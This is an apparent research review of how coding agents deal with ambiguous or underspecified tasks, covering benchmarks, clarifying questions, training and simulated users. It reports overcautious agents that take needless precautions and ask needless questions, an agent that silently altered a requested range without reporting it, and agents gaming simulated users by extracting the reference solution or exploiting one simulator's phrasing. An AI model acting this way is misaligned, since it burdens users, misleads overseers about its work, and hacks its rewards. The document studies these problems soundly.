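The argument is plausible for weak tests. If a test checks the number itself, a wrong 0 fails just as a crash does. Falling back to 0 helps only when a test checks only that the program keeps running, or when 0 happens to be the expected result. The reward would then favour defensive code because of gaps in the tests, which have little to do with whether the description is ambiguous.

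*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight finished models on 200 pairs of programming tasks. In each pair, one version includes a fact that makes a precaution unnecessary, for example that a file can easily be regenerated, and the other version removes or reverses that fact. When the fact was present, agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model. These precautions included needless backups, repeated tests and requests to confirm a decision the user had already made. Of the runs with an unnecessary precaution, 92.7% passed the task's tests, so a reward based on those tests would rarely discourage the habit.

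That doesn't show that such rewards create the habit. Two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, had the lowest and highest rates, so the habit varies widely even within one company's products. The agents also responded to the evidence, taking the precaution in 48.4% of runs without the fact and 24.2% of runs with it.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, found less over-editing than complaints about coding agents suggest. They removed one block of changed lines at a time from 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the patch still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of about 11% of an agent's blocks were unneeded, compared with nearly 14% for human developers. On DeepSWE, both figures were a little above 20%.

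The comparison on SWE-bench Verified is sensitive to which blocks count as needed. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if removing it changed behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch, the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers. The method can also miss hedges like the flag in `largest`. The flag is in the same block as the filter, and removing that block breaks the function, so the flag would count as needed.

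Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to add flexibility that nobody requested. It doesn't explain why, but it offers a prompt to discourage this, including the advice that a simple feature "doesn't need extra configurability".

None of these sources isolates ambiguity as a cause of options, compatibility code or defensive code, or compares the same model before and after training on hidden tests. To isolate the cause, researchers would need to train two copies of one model with the same tests, one on ambiguous descriptions and the other on clarified ones. If the limit on hedging is right, the copy trained on ambiguous descriptions should write more aliases wherever names vary, but no more options than the other. A rise in options would need another explanation, such as imitation of human code or training on people's preferences.

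### What the user gets

An option that doesn't help a program pass the tests may still be useful. For example, a team that wants the largest integer in one report and the largest number of any kind in another can use `largest` for both. But a user who only ever wants one behaviour still has to read about, test and maintain the option. Each independent on-off option also doubles the number of combinations to check, so five options give 2⁵ = 32.

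Reviewers may also object to the extra options. A rubric in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) classes a patch as overengineered if it adds options "for flexibility that isn't required". Much of the rubric bases what a patch needs on the reference solution. For an ambiguous task, that could penalise an option that serves another valid reading, just because the task's author never thought of it.

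Developers seem to dislike unnecessary additions. Luo and colleagues had 20 developers rate 800 successful runs without telling them which model produced each. The developers would accept the result unchanged in 38% of cases with an unnecessary precaution and 78% of cases without one. The study covered precautions in general, so it is only indirect evidence about added options.

Stating an assumption doesn't affect the score either, but it burdens the user much less. It works best with an example input for which the readings give different outputs, as in "Decimals count, so [3, 7.5, 'b'] gives 7.5". Even someone who doesn't read code can then easily check the choice.

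*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (Inguglia, 2026) describes a test in which two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, received the same written instructions to hide 100 simulated black-hole signals in simulated detector noise and then find them. The instructions contained three mistakes, including a command option that didn't exist and files numbered from 1 instead of 0. Codex reported each mistake, fixed it and restarted the affected step, while Claude Code fixed all three without reporting them. Both found every signal, Claude Code in 3.4 minutes and Codex in 15.9, but only Codex's report gave Inguglia the chance to correct the instructions for next time.

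In a second run, Inguglia asked for signals with a strength between 7 and 50, where anything above 8 counted as detected. Claude Code used 8 to 48 without saying so and found all 100. Codex used the range as written and found 99. Inguglia calls the instruction ambiguous because it didn't say how to treat the threshold, though he considers Codex's version more faithful. It is hard to defend 8 as a reading of 7. Neither agent mentioned the ambiguity. Perhaps Codex reported the earlier mistakes because they interfered with the program, while the unclear range did not. This is only a guess, since it rests on one simple task run twice.

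Stating an assumption can also be cheaper than asking. A question costs the user *c* every time, while a stated assumption costs them a correction, *d*, only when the guess is wrong. Leaving aside the time it takes to read the sentence, stating the assumption is cheaper when

(1 − *m*)*d* < *c*.

At *m* = 0.9, asking becomes the better choice only when a correction is more than ten times as much trouble as a question. At *m* = 0.5, the threshold is twice as much. This assumes that the user reads the sentence and notices the mistake, and that the mistake can be undone. If the program has already deleted the wrong files, *d* may be far larger than the trouble of any question.

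## Asking the user which reading is meant

Asking is the safer choice when a wrong guess would be hard to undo, but asking usefully takes three skills. In MBPP/294, the assistant has to notice that "maximum value" doesn't specify whether decimals count, ask something like "Should [3, 7.5, 'b'] give 7.5 or 3?", and write the filter that matches the answer. It may never think of decimals, ask about empty lists instead, or be told "whole numbers only" and still write a program that counts 7.5. A pass rate alone doesn't show which of these errors occurred.

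### Noticing that something is open

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) started from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary that kept the technical terms and dropped most of the detail. GPT-4o also played the user, who answered only from the full issue and replied "I don't have that information" if the issue didn't contain the answer.

Each model received either the full issue or the summary, to test whether it noticed when information was missing. A neutral instruction said that the model could ask questions if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that questions were critical to success. An ideal assistant would ask about every summary and none of the full issues. The table shows how often the models asked.

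| Model | Full issues, neutral | Summaries, neutral | Full issues, strong | Summaries, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 56% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 34% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 69% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 43% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models almost never asked questions when given no instruction about them. Encouraging questions made Llama 3.1 ask about nearly everything but made Deepseek-v2 ask less. Under the strong instruction, only Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished well between full issues and summaries, although the difference should have been easy to see because the summaries had much less detail.

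The columns for full issues measure needless questions, and small percentages there matter more than they seem to. The experiment used equal numbers of full issues and summaries. If only one task in ten lacked information, Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong instruction would question 8.2% of all tasks for good reason and 2.7% without one, so a quarter of its interruptions would be needless. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 the share would be 78%. (This assumes that the measured rates stay the same on the new mix of tasks.)

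Developers can also have a separate agent notice when information is missing. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent look for missing information while another wrote the code, again on a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two-agent system solved 69.4% of the tasks and a single agent solved 61.2%. The two-agent system also asked more on complex tasks than on simple ones. These figures come from the March 2026 version. The revised abstract also gives 69.4%, but across proprietary and open-weight models. Darji and Lutellier (2025) had proposed a similar division in *Curiosity by Design*, with one trained model to classify a request as clear or unclear and another to write the question.

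### A question whose answer changes the code

An assistant that knows something is missing can still ask about the wrong thing. In the clarification simulation on MBPP, the model wrote its programs first and could ask only about differences between them. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order by first collecting many candidate questions and then testing whether each one matters.

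For MBPP/294, a candidate question might be "Do decimals count?" CONTRA writes down two plausible answers, in this case yes and no. It drops the question if the question is unrelated to required behaviour or the description already settles it. Otherwise it generates three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An answer's result on an input is stable if at least two of its three programs agree. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two answers have different stable results on some input. On [3, 7.5, 'b'], the programs for "yes" should return 7.5 and those for "no" should return 3, so CONTRA keeps this question. It would drop "Should the function use a loop?" because both answers give the same results.

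This is a search for a distinguishing input, and it can work even when a model's unprompted programs all behave alike, because CONTRA has the model follow each answer in turn. It still depends on the model thinking of the question and on the inputs used. If no list has a decimal larger than all its integers, CONTRA drops the question about decimals. Fang and colleagues note that a failed check doesn't prove that the answers are equivalent.

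CONTRA was tested on ClarifyCodeBench. The benchmark has 419 underspecified programming tasks, each with a list of questions worth asking, and 80 fully specified tasks. Each method could ask up to five questions per task. Precision is the share of the method's questions that match a listed question it hadn't yet covered, so it falls with every needless question. Recall is the share of listed questions that the method asked, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The scores are averages over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

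| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume, with a separate agent for noticing | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT, asking when programs disagree | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

GPT-5.5 on its own asked only 15% of the listed questions, so the failure to ask isn't limited to older models. When Fang and colleagues removed the check on program behaviour for GPT-5-mini, precision fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, which suggests that the check filters out poor questions. Recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%, because the check sometimes discards good questions too.

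Yet better questions hardly improved the finished programs. With GPT-5.5, the pass rate was 62.5% with a direct prompt, 63.7% with Ask-or-Assume and 64.6% with CONTRA. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 56.1%, 55.5% and 57.3%. Perhaps the models already guess most of the details correctly, so even a well-chosen question adds little. Ask-or-Assume's separate agent gained eight points on repository issues, but here it gained about one with GPT-5.5 and lost about half a point with Gemini. Its benefit probably depends on how much the task leaves out.

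Fang and colleagues counted how often each system asked any questions on the 80 fully specified tasks. With the same small Qwen model, CONTRA and Claude Code each asked on 5% of these tasks, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, asked on 32.5%.

The number of turns also matters to the person answering. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured it on 750 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o made three unclear versions of each problem: one without the goal, one without technical constraints, and one with a vague word in place of a precise one. Three senior engineers reviewed the results. The simulated user is a fixed script that links each topic to an answer, so a question about sort order, for example, always gets "Sort it descending."

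If *P* is the set of removed details and *R* the set the assistant recovers, ClarEval reports the recall |*R*|/|*P*| and the average turn in which the assistant recovered a detail. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the details, on average in turn 1.49, because it tends to put several questions into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3%, on average in turn 2.40, often asking about one detail and only later realising that it needed another. The average turn can flatter an assistant that gives up early, since it ignores details the assistant never recovers. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, scored 1.58 while recovering only 39.6%. Li and colleagues therefore add a combined score,

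EAR = (1/|*P*|) Σ 1/log₂(*t_p* + 1),

where the sum runs over the recovered details and *t_p* is the turn in which the assistant recovered detail *p*. A detail recovered in turn 1 counts fully, one in turn 3 counts half, and one the assistant never recovers counts nothing. By this score GPT5-Coder gets 0.72 and Aider 0.29. Every ClarEval task is unclear, however, so the benchmark can't show how often an assistant bothers people about clear ones.

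### Using the answer

In another part of the Ambig-SWE study, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required every model to talk to the user. Since the models didn't have to notice the ambiguity themselves, this comparison tests how well they asked questions and used the answers. Talking to the user raised the share of solved issues by up to 74% over working from the summaries alone, a relative gain equivalent to going from 20% to about 35%. With the user's help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54% of its own.

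A model can get useful answers without using them well. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information, measured by how much the answers added to the summary (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Some of that gap comes from programming ability. Qwen 3 Coder is a clearer example, because it often asked which files to change and then searched the code for them even after getting the answer. It solved 52.4% of the issues where it had obtained file locations and 55.4% of the others, but the two groups contain different issues, and it may have asked for locations more often on the harder ones.

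*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates understanding from coding more carefully. It builds 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each of which had paid at least 4,000 dollars. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, who has the complete requirements. A supervising model checks the client's replies. When the agent has finished asking, its conversation becomes the starting point for two runs. In one, it writes the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants (512 across all tasks). The runs are separate so that these questions can't give the agent hints for the code.

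GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, delivering 67% of the projects and scoring 87.5% on the questions about requirements. For two smaller models, Li and colleagues also varied what the agent could learn.

| Projects delivered | No client | Client answers questions | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closes 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The rest comes from requirements that the agent never asked about or didn't take in. Even when given all the requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna fails a quarter of the projects, and asking could not have prevented those failures.

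Failing to take in an answer was less common. The models later misdescribed 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the model gave a correct description but wrote code that failed the tests. Code passed a requirement's tests in 86% to 91% of cases when the model described the requirement correctly, and in 34% to 68% when it described it incorrectly. Asking an assistant to restate its understanding of the requirements before it writes any code might therefore catch some mistakes, though Li and colleagues didn't test that.

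### Training a model to ask

Developers often train assistants by comparing two replies and rewarding the better one. If they judge only those replies, a clarifying question can easily score lower than a confident guess because the question contains no program. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) had a simulated user answer the question and the model reply again, then scored the question based on that later reply.

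A clarifying question that leads to the right program can be better than a guess that suits only some users, when responses are judged over two turns. Zhang, Knox and Choi studied this in question answering rather than code, using questions with several accepted interpretations. Models trained on comparisons of responses judged over two turns did better than models trained on ordinary comparisons, and could learn when to ask. This early work fits genuine ambiguity better than much later work because it treats several interpretations as legitimate.

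Later work on code has mostly rewarded models for finding gaps in the task description. In *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?*, Wu, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic examples of unclear tasks. On tasks that needed clarification, their model asked questions 63.6% of the time and had a good-question rate of 51.9%, more than double that of models without this fine-tuning.

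*Asking What Matters*, by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), gives the most detailed account of such training. They trained Qwen3 8B to write a set of questions before another model, Seed OSS 36B, starts coding. To build the training data, they had DeepSeek-V3 remove selected information from real GitHub issues, list what was missing, and turn each gap into a question. A filter then dropped any question that mentioned something named only in the full issue, since the question-writing model couldn't have known about it. This produced 3,000 pairs for supervised training, in which the model imitates the example questions, and 1,000 further issues for reinforcement learning.

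After the supervised stage, the model often asked for things the issue already stated, or used generic questions that would fit any issue. Passing the tests would be the obvious reward for fixing this. But each set of questions would then need a coding run of up to 30 steps, and the result wouldn't show which question had helped. The reward instead averages four scores from a judge model, Qwen 3 32B:

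- the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer;
- the share that don't resemble other questions, whether for the same issue or for others in the batch;
- the share whose answers appear in the full issue, which stands in for what a user could know;
- the average weight of the kinds of information requested, with error messages and other signs of failure weighted highest.

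The judge applies them in this order. If a set falls below a threshold, the judge stops and gives it no reward. Without this rule, a model could score well on the third item by asking for facts it already has.

The weights come from an experiment on 700 shortened issues. Removing information cut the coding model's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%, and the presence of error information predicted success best, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The study is inconsistent about what naturally unclear issues lack. In its table, 65% of them are missing error information, but the text gives that figure for expected behaviour. The case for the weights rests partly on the claim that the most useful information isn't what issues most often lack, but that claim is false if the table is right.

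The finished module was then tried on 250 shortened issues from projects outside the training data.

| Source of the questions | Questions per issue | Answerable | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | n/a | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, supervised training only | 1.5 | 38.2% | 24.2% |
| Full training, without the score for answerable questions | 2.5 | 34.1% | 24.4% |
| Full training, without the weights | 2.2 | 39.0% | 32.0% |
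| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 36.9% | 35.6% |
| Full training | 3.0 | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| None, but with the full issue | 0 | n/a | 41.6% |

Supervised training on example questions achieved little, and nearly all of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The fully trained model solved only three more of the 250 issues than GPT-5 did, so the reduction in questions is the more convincing result. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the third row of results that unanswerable questions harm the coding model. That may be so, but the share of answerable questions isn't the whole explanation, because the model with only supervised training had a higher share than the fully trained one, yet hardly more issues were solved with its questions than with none.

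*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a related method that rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. The method is for assistants that use tools for tasks such as changing an order, not for coding.

### What the simulated user knows

Almost all of these results for code concern missing information. To make a test task, researchers usually take a clear description, remove or blur part of it, and give the original to the simulated user, so the answer exists before the assistant asks. Despite the name *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that they study requests with key information left out, and they reserve "ambiguity" for requests with several interpretations.

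The size of the losses supports this. In ClarEval, GPT-4o solved 89% of the clarified problems and only 8.9% of the unclear ones. If each unclear problem had just two equally likely readings, a model that codes this well should still pass about 45% of the time by guessing. The much lower rate means that most of the descriptions no longer contained enough information to guess the task. GPT-5.6 Luna's score of 6% without a client in SWE-Clar is further evidence of this.

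A genuinely ambiguous task differs because even its full description has two readings. Suppose the full issue calls for "the maximum value in a given heterogeneous list" and doesn't specify how to treat decimals. If the assistant asks whether 7.5 counts, the user in Ambig-SWE would reply that it doesn't have that information. The reward in *Asking What Matters* would mark the question as unanswerable, because the full issue doesn't contain the answer, and would lower the assistant's score for asking it. This follows from the definitions, and nobody has measured how often it happens. But training with this reward could discourage a model from asking the question that genuine ambiguity calls for. Some of the 63% of the trained model's questions that didn't count as answerable may have been good.

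A simulated user who is given the reference solution, as in ColBench, could answer the question about decimals, but only from the code. ClarifyCodeBench relies on a written list of questions, so a sensible question that isn't on the list lowers precision just as a pointless one does.

The CAPA benchmark comes closer to testing a choice between readings. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "normalize" some data. This can correctly mean either rescaling the values to lie between a minimum and a maximum or expressing each one as a distance from the average in standard deviations. In CAPA, each simulated user always resolves such ambiguities in the same way, and the assistant can read five of that user's earlier sessions. It should ask only if they don't reveal the user's habit. This is a sensible way to avoid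 repeating questions, and CAPA measures something the other benchmarks miss. But the user still has a fixed habit to discover, and the tasks are HumanEval exercises from which the researchers removed or obscured requirements.

### Users who haven't decided

Real clients don't always have an answer ready. When Li and colleagues analysed the conversations behind SWE-Clar, they found that some clients had changed their requirements. They gave the simulated client a fixed, final version, so it has from the start what the real client may have worked out gradually. Of the requirements that clients disclosed after the initial request, on average 69% came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, but the timing doesn't show whether the client had just decided on them or hadn't mentioned them before.

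None of the experiments described here scored an assistant on a user without a settled preference, so it is partly conjecture which methods would work for such users. CONTRA's check should transfer best, because whether two answers lead to different programs doesn't depend on whether the user has chosen one. Models' skill at noticing that a request is unclear may transfer less well if they learned it from shortened issues, which visibly lack detail, because an ambiguous description can look complete.

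If the user answers "I don't mind", the assistant should stop asking, pick a reading and say which one it picked. Under the condition for asking, though, a question that gets this answer never makes up for a penalty. The user may form a preference only on seeing the choice. Someone who never thought about decimals might answer at once when asked whether [3, 7.5, 'b'] should give 7.5 or 3. The question would then have helped to create the preference, and its wording could influence which option the user chooses.

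Showing the choice after the work is done may suit such a user better. Fang and colleagues also built CONTRA into a plugin for Claude Code that reviews each finished change and lists the decisions the request left open. They compared Claude Code's final reports with and without the plugin on 40 small tasks from real Python projects. For each decision, a user would need to know what the request left open, what the assistant did, and a plausible alternative. The reports included all three for 2.9% of the decisions they listed without the plugin, and for 46.3% with it. A language model judged the reports, and the study didn't measure whether the plugin helped developers catch more unwanted choices.

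## Learning the habits of the simulated user

A real user may not care whether decimals count in MBPP/294, but a simulated user that reads the reference solution can almost always find an answer there. An assistant trained with the simulated user may learn to ask good questions, or it may learn a way of questioning that works only on a user who can see the solution.

### How an integer check becomes a preference

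In an invented exchange, the assistant asks, "Should [3, 7.5, 'b'] give 7.5 or 3?" A real user whose lists never contain decimals might reply, "Either is fine." A simulated user with the reference solution in its prompt finds the integer check and replies, "It should give 3, because only integers count." The assistant then asks what should happen if a list contains no integers. The real user might say, "I hadn't thought about that. Maybe return nothing?" The simulated user replies, "It should raise an error," because the reference solution stops with an error on such a list.

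Both of the simulated user's replies describe the code correctly. But the code's author may have excluded decimals by accident, and probably never decided that the function should crash. The assistant can't tell from the replies which behaviors were deliberate.

Zhou and colleagues designed ColBench so that the goal of each task is to re-create the same product as the reference. The simulated user therefore wants whatever the reference code does. In their prompt for testing models on the programming tasks, they call the problem "highly personalized" and tell the model to ask about "hidden information and implicit constraints". That description fits the benchmark, but it would not fit a person who would accept either of two valid programs.

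An assistant that learns its habits from the simulated user is likely to ask real users too many questions. Suppose an answer helps 90% of the time, the best guess is right 90% of the time, and each question carries a penalty of 0.05. The question's benefit is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so it is worth asking. Now suppose that half of real users don't mind which reading they get. A guess can't disappoint them, so the question's average benefit falls to 0.045, which is less than the penalty, but the assistant would still ask.

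### Needs, code and phrasing

An assistant can raise its score with a simulated user in three quite different ways:

- **Asking about needs.** "Will your lists contain decimals, and should they count?" A person could answer this without seeing any code.
- **Extracting the solution.** "Which types does the function check for?" is followed by "What does it do with the items that are left?" and so on, until the assistant can rebuild the program.
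- **Exploiting one model's phrasing.** Perhaps a particular model lists every condition in the code whenever a question ends with "Is there anything else I should handle?" Another model, or a person, might just say no.

ColBench's ban on code in the user's answers doesn't prevent extraction. Under the test prompt, the assistant should expect answers of about two sentences. Ten rounds could therefore yield nearly 20 sentences, enough to describe much of a short function in ordinary language.

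The pass rate rises in all three cases. A researcher could tell them apart by changing the simulated user after training and measuring the pass rate again. The predictions below follow from the definitions and assume that the written brief covers everything the tests check.

| Change after training | Asks about needs | Extracts the solution | Exploits phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model plays the user and reads the same code | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls |
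| The same model plays the user from a written brief, without the code | Score holds | Score falls | Score may hold or fall |
| People play the user from the same brief | Score holds | Score falls | Score falls |

The assistant's questions are also evidence. A researcher could show them to people who know what the program is for but have never seen the code, and measure what share of the questions these people can answer. If that share falls during training while the pass rate rises, the assistant is probably learning to extract details of the reference solution. Questions about example inputs need some care. "What should [3, 7.5, 'b'] give?" is a good question for a person, but a long series of such questions could map out the reference solution's behaviour.

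Zhou and colleagues report no test of this kind, so the gains from SWEET-RL could come from better questions about needs, from extraction, or from both. The method might encourage extraction because its critic has access to the reference code. A question that brings out a line of that code could get a high score whether or not a real user would care about the answer. This is conjecture, but reading the trained model's questions would be an easy way to check it.

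### LOGIGEN's two temperatures

The most direct evidence that an agent can adapt too closely to one simulated user comes from tool use, not coding. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 tasks in which an agent serves a customer, played by a language model, by changing records in a database. For example, the agent might book a business trip under a company's travel rules. The reward depends on whether the database reaches a target state.

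In their experiment on what they call user-simulator hacking, Zeng and colleagues trained two agents from Qwen-32B on a subset of the tasks, without the preparatory fine-tuning used in their main runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer for both agents, and the only difference was its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Its phrasing stays much the same from one reply to the next at 0.1, the setting used for one agent, and varies more at 1.0, the setting used for the other. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, first with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and then with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had encountered in training.

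| | Trained at temperature 0.1 | Trained at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | High throughout, with no decline | No result described |
| Test with GPT-4.1 | Retail score peaked around steps 600–700, then fell sharply | Stable or improving, and eventually higher |

Zeng and colleagues plot these scores as curves and don't state the size of the fall. The score fell only with the unfamiliar customer, whereas a general loss of skill would have lowered it with both. Someone who watched only the training reward, or tested only with DeepSeek-V3.2, would have chosen the worse agent.

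Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to phrase its questions so that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave favourable replies. They infer this from the curves and show no conversations in which it happens. A simpler possibility is that the agent had seen too few ways of wording a request and coped badly with new ones, without drawing any hints from its customer. Transcripts would help decide between these explanations. The comparison covers only one unfamiliar customer, so we don't know how well the effect generalises.

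Extraction is an unlikely explanation, because the simulated customer didn't have a solution to reveal. It worked from a description of goals and constraints, from which the researchers had removed tool names, database structure and internal identifiers. A ColBench user does have the solution, so an agent trained there could learn both to extract it and to fit that user's habits.

This experiment gives a reason to re-examine Zeng and colleagues' main result. Their best model solved 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7% before training, but DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in both training and that test. They trained it at the higher temperature, which should help, but a test with GPT-4.1 as the customer would have been more convincing.

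Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a less consistent result in *Not Every User Says It All*, from a small exploratory study that was also on tool use. They trained agents with either gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, two open OpenAI models, simulating the user. After four passes over the data, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. After eight passes, the ordering had reversed. So an agent's advantage with its training simulator doesn't always grow steadily, and a comparison at a single point in training can mislead.

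### What simulated users give away

A simulated user can also make a task easier by volunteering requirements that a real user would have raised later or not at all. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) measured this in *SWE-WhatIf* by replaying 89 recorded real coding sessions with new coding agents while a language model played the original user. They compared several ways of instructing that model, and another model labelled the errors. The table shows the share of replays with at least one error of each kind.

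| What the simulated user works from | Asked for something too early | Asked for work the real user never requested | Let the agent continue where the real user stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the user's goals and criteria | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% |
| The same list, played as a terse colleague who reveals one item at a time | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% |
| A script of the user's recorded messages | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% |
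| Goals and criteria, plus the conditions under which the user raised them | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% |

A model that has a complete list tends to recite it. Telling the model to be terse reduces this, and giving it explicit conditions for each request reduces it further. Reference code is also a kind of complete list, so a simulated user that reads it may volunteer details too, though Kim and colleagues didn't test that. Much of the unrequested work consisted of requests to paste a list of changes or rerun the checks, which add no new requirement to the program, so it is less worrying than it sounds.

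To test whether the usual quality measures would catch such faults, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added ten faults to simulated users in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. In one, called front-loading, the user's opening messages state requirements that would normally emerge later. In another, the user approves broken work. Of three existing sets of measures, two detected six of the ten faults and one detected five. The researchers' own set detected all ten. The results don't show how often ordinary simulated users have these faults.

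Detection also depended on how common a fault was. The best measure separated faulty samples from normal ones with a score of 0.96 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) when every conversation in a sample was front-loaded, but only 0.56 when one in ten was. When the simulated user approved broken work in every conversation, the best measure from one existing set scored 0.01. It almost always rated the faulty sample higher than the normal one, so a developer who used it to choose a simulated user would have picked one that approves broken work.

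Some of the researchers' examples come from simulated users with no added faults. In one session, the real user had asked for a video channel with a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both images and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". An assistant that states its assumptions relies on the user to object to a wrong one, which this simulated user would be unlikely to do.

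In another session, the real user complained that a program was "just like not updating". The simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, instead named the faulty call in the code and said how to fix it. Across the 351 sessions in that comparison, the simulated user's messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did.

One of the new measures might help to detect extraction. It uses *u*, the share of the task information in a conversation that comes from the user, and divides the odds, *u*/(1 − *u*), for simulated users by the odds for real ones. If real users supply 40% of the information and simulated users 60%, the odds are 0.67 and 1.5, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio that kept rising during training would suggest that the assistant was drawing out more than people would normally tell it, but this use is untested. In the researchers' experiments, other measures gave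 the clearest signals of front-loading and of users who debug for the agent.

### Varied users, unfamiliar users and people

A designer can make the simulated user less predictable. A higher temperature helped in LOGIGEN, and Zeng and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, mixing several models, giving the user different personalities, or adding interruptions and mistakes. Variety should make it harder to exploit one model's phrasing, but it does little against extraction, because ten different models given the same integer check will all answer that 7.5 doesn't count.

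Less informative users don't automatically teach better questions either. In the main experiments by Bao and colleagues, a filter replaced random sentences in the user's replies with a marker for inaudible speech. On retail tasks, an agent trained with complete replies succeeded 53.9% of the time with complete replies and 41.2% with about 40% of the sentences missing. An agent trained with that many gaps reached only 39.2% under the same conditions. On booking tasks, a prompt that made agents ask five times as often after a gap changed success by less than two points. These users had stated their requirements and the words were lost, which isn't the same as never having stated them. Still, the result is a warning against expecting that an awkward user will be enough to make an assistant ask well. (A different training method, in which the agent keeps a written record of what is missing, did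 make training with gaps useful on the booking tasks.)

Testing with an unfamiliar simulated user takes little effort, and LOGIGEN shows that it can reveal a problem that doesn't appear with the training user. The reversal in Bao and colleagues' study suggests repeating the test at several points in training. But if the new user reads the same reference solution, an assistant that extracts code from the user will pass easily. The new user therefore needs a different source of information as well as a different model.

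The strongest test uses people who haven't seen the code. Researchers would only need to give each person a purpose for the program, let the assistant ask questions, and record how often the person answers, how often they have no preference, and whether they accept the result. Kim and colleagues' user study shows that small comparisons with people are feasible, although it tested the simulated users rather than a trained assistant. When 16 developers read replays of their own sessions, they marked 49% of the simulated replies as "Sounds like me", 38% as partly so and 13% as unlike them.

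### What a simulated user may reveal

The easiest way to prevent extraction is to withhold the reference solution from the simulated user. The designer can instead write a brief that states what the user wants and why, and instruct the simulated user to answer only from that brief. For MBPP/294, the brief could read, "I have lists from a form where people typed either their name or their age, and I need the highest age."

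| The assistant asks | What the brief settles | Permitted reply |
|---|---|---|
| Should the function ignore text? | It settles the matter | "Yes, I only want the highest age." |
| Should decimals count? | Either choice serves the purpose | "Either is fine, the ages are whole numbers." |
| What if nobody typed an age? | Nothing, and the user might care | "I haven't thought about that." |
| Which types does the function check? | Nothing, and the question is about code | "I don't know, I haven't seen any code." |

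The second and third replies should stay distinct. "Either is fine" lets the assistant choose, while "I haven't thought about that" invites it to propose something and see how the user reacts. The simulated user in Ambig-SWE couldn't express this difference because it replied "I don't have that information" whenever the full issue held no answer.

A brief works only if its contents come from a user's needs. If a language model writes it from the reference solution, a detail such as "integers only" can end up in the brief even if no user needs it. Recordings of real users are a better source, but they carry a similar risk. Kim and colleagues take their criteria from what users said and from results that users accepted without comment. If the recorded agent ignored decimals and nobody objected, the simulated user could later insist that decimals be ignored. They reduce this risk by having a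 model review the criteria and flag any that are too prescriptive, such as a demand for a particular function name. Their simulated user also ignores anything the recording has no evidence about, so it might not react to a choice that the real person would have noticed.

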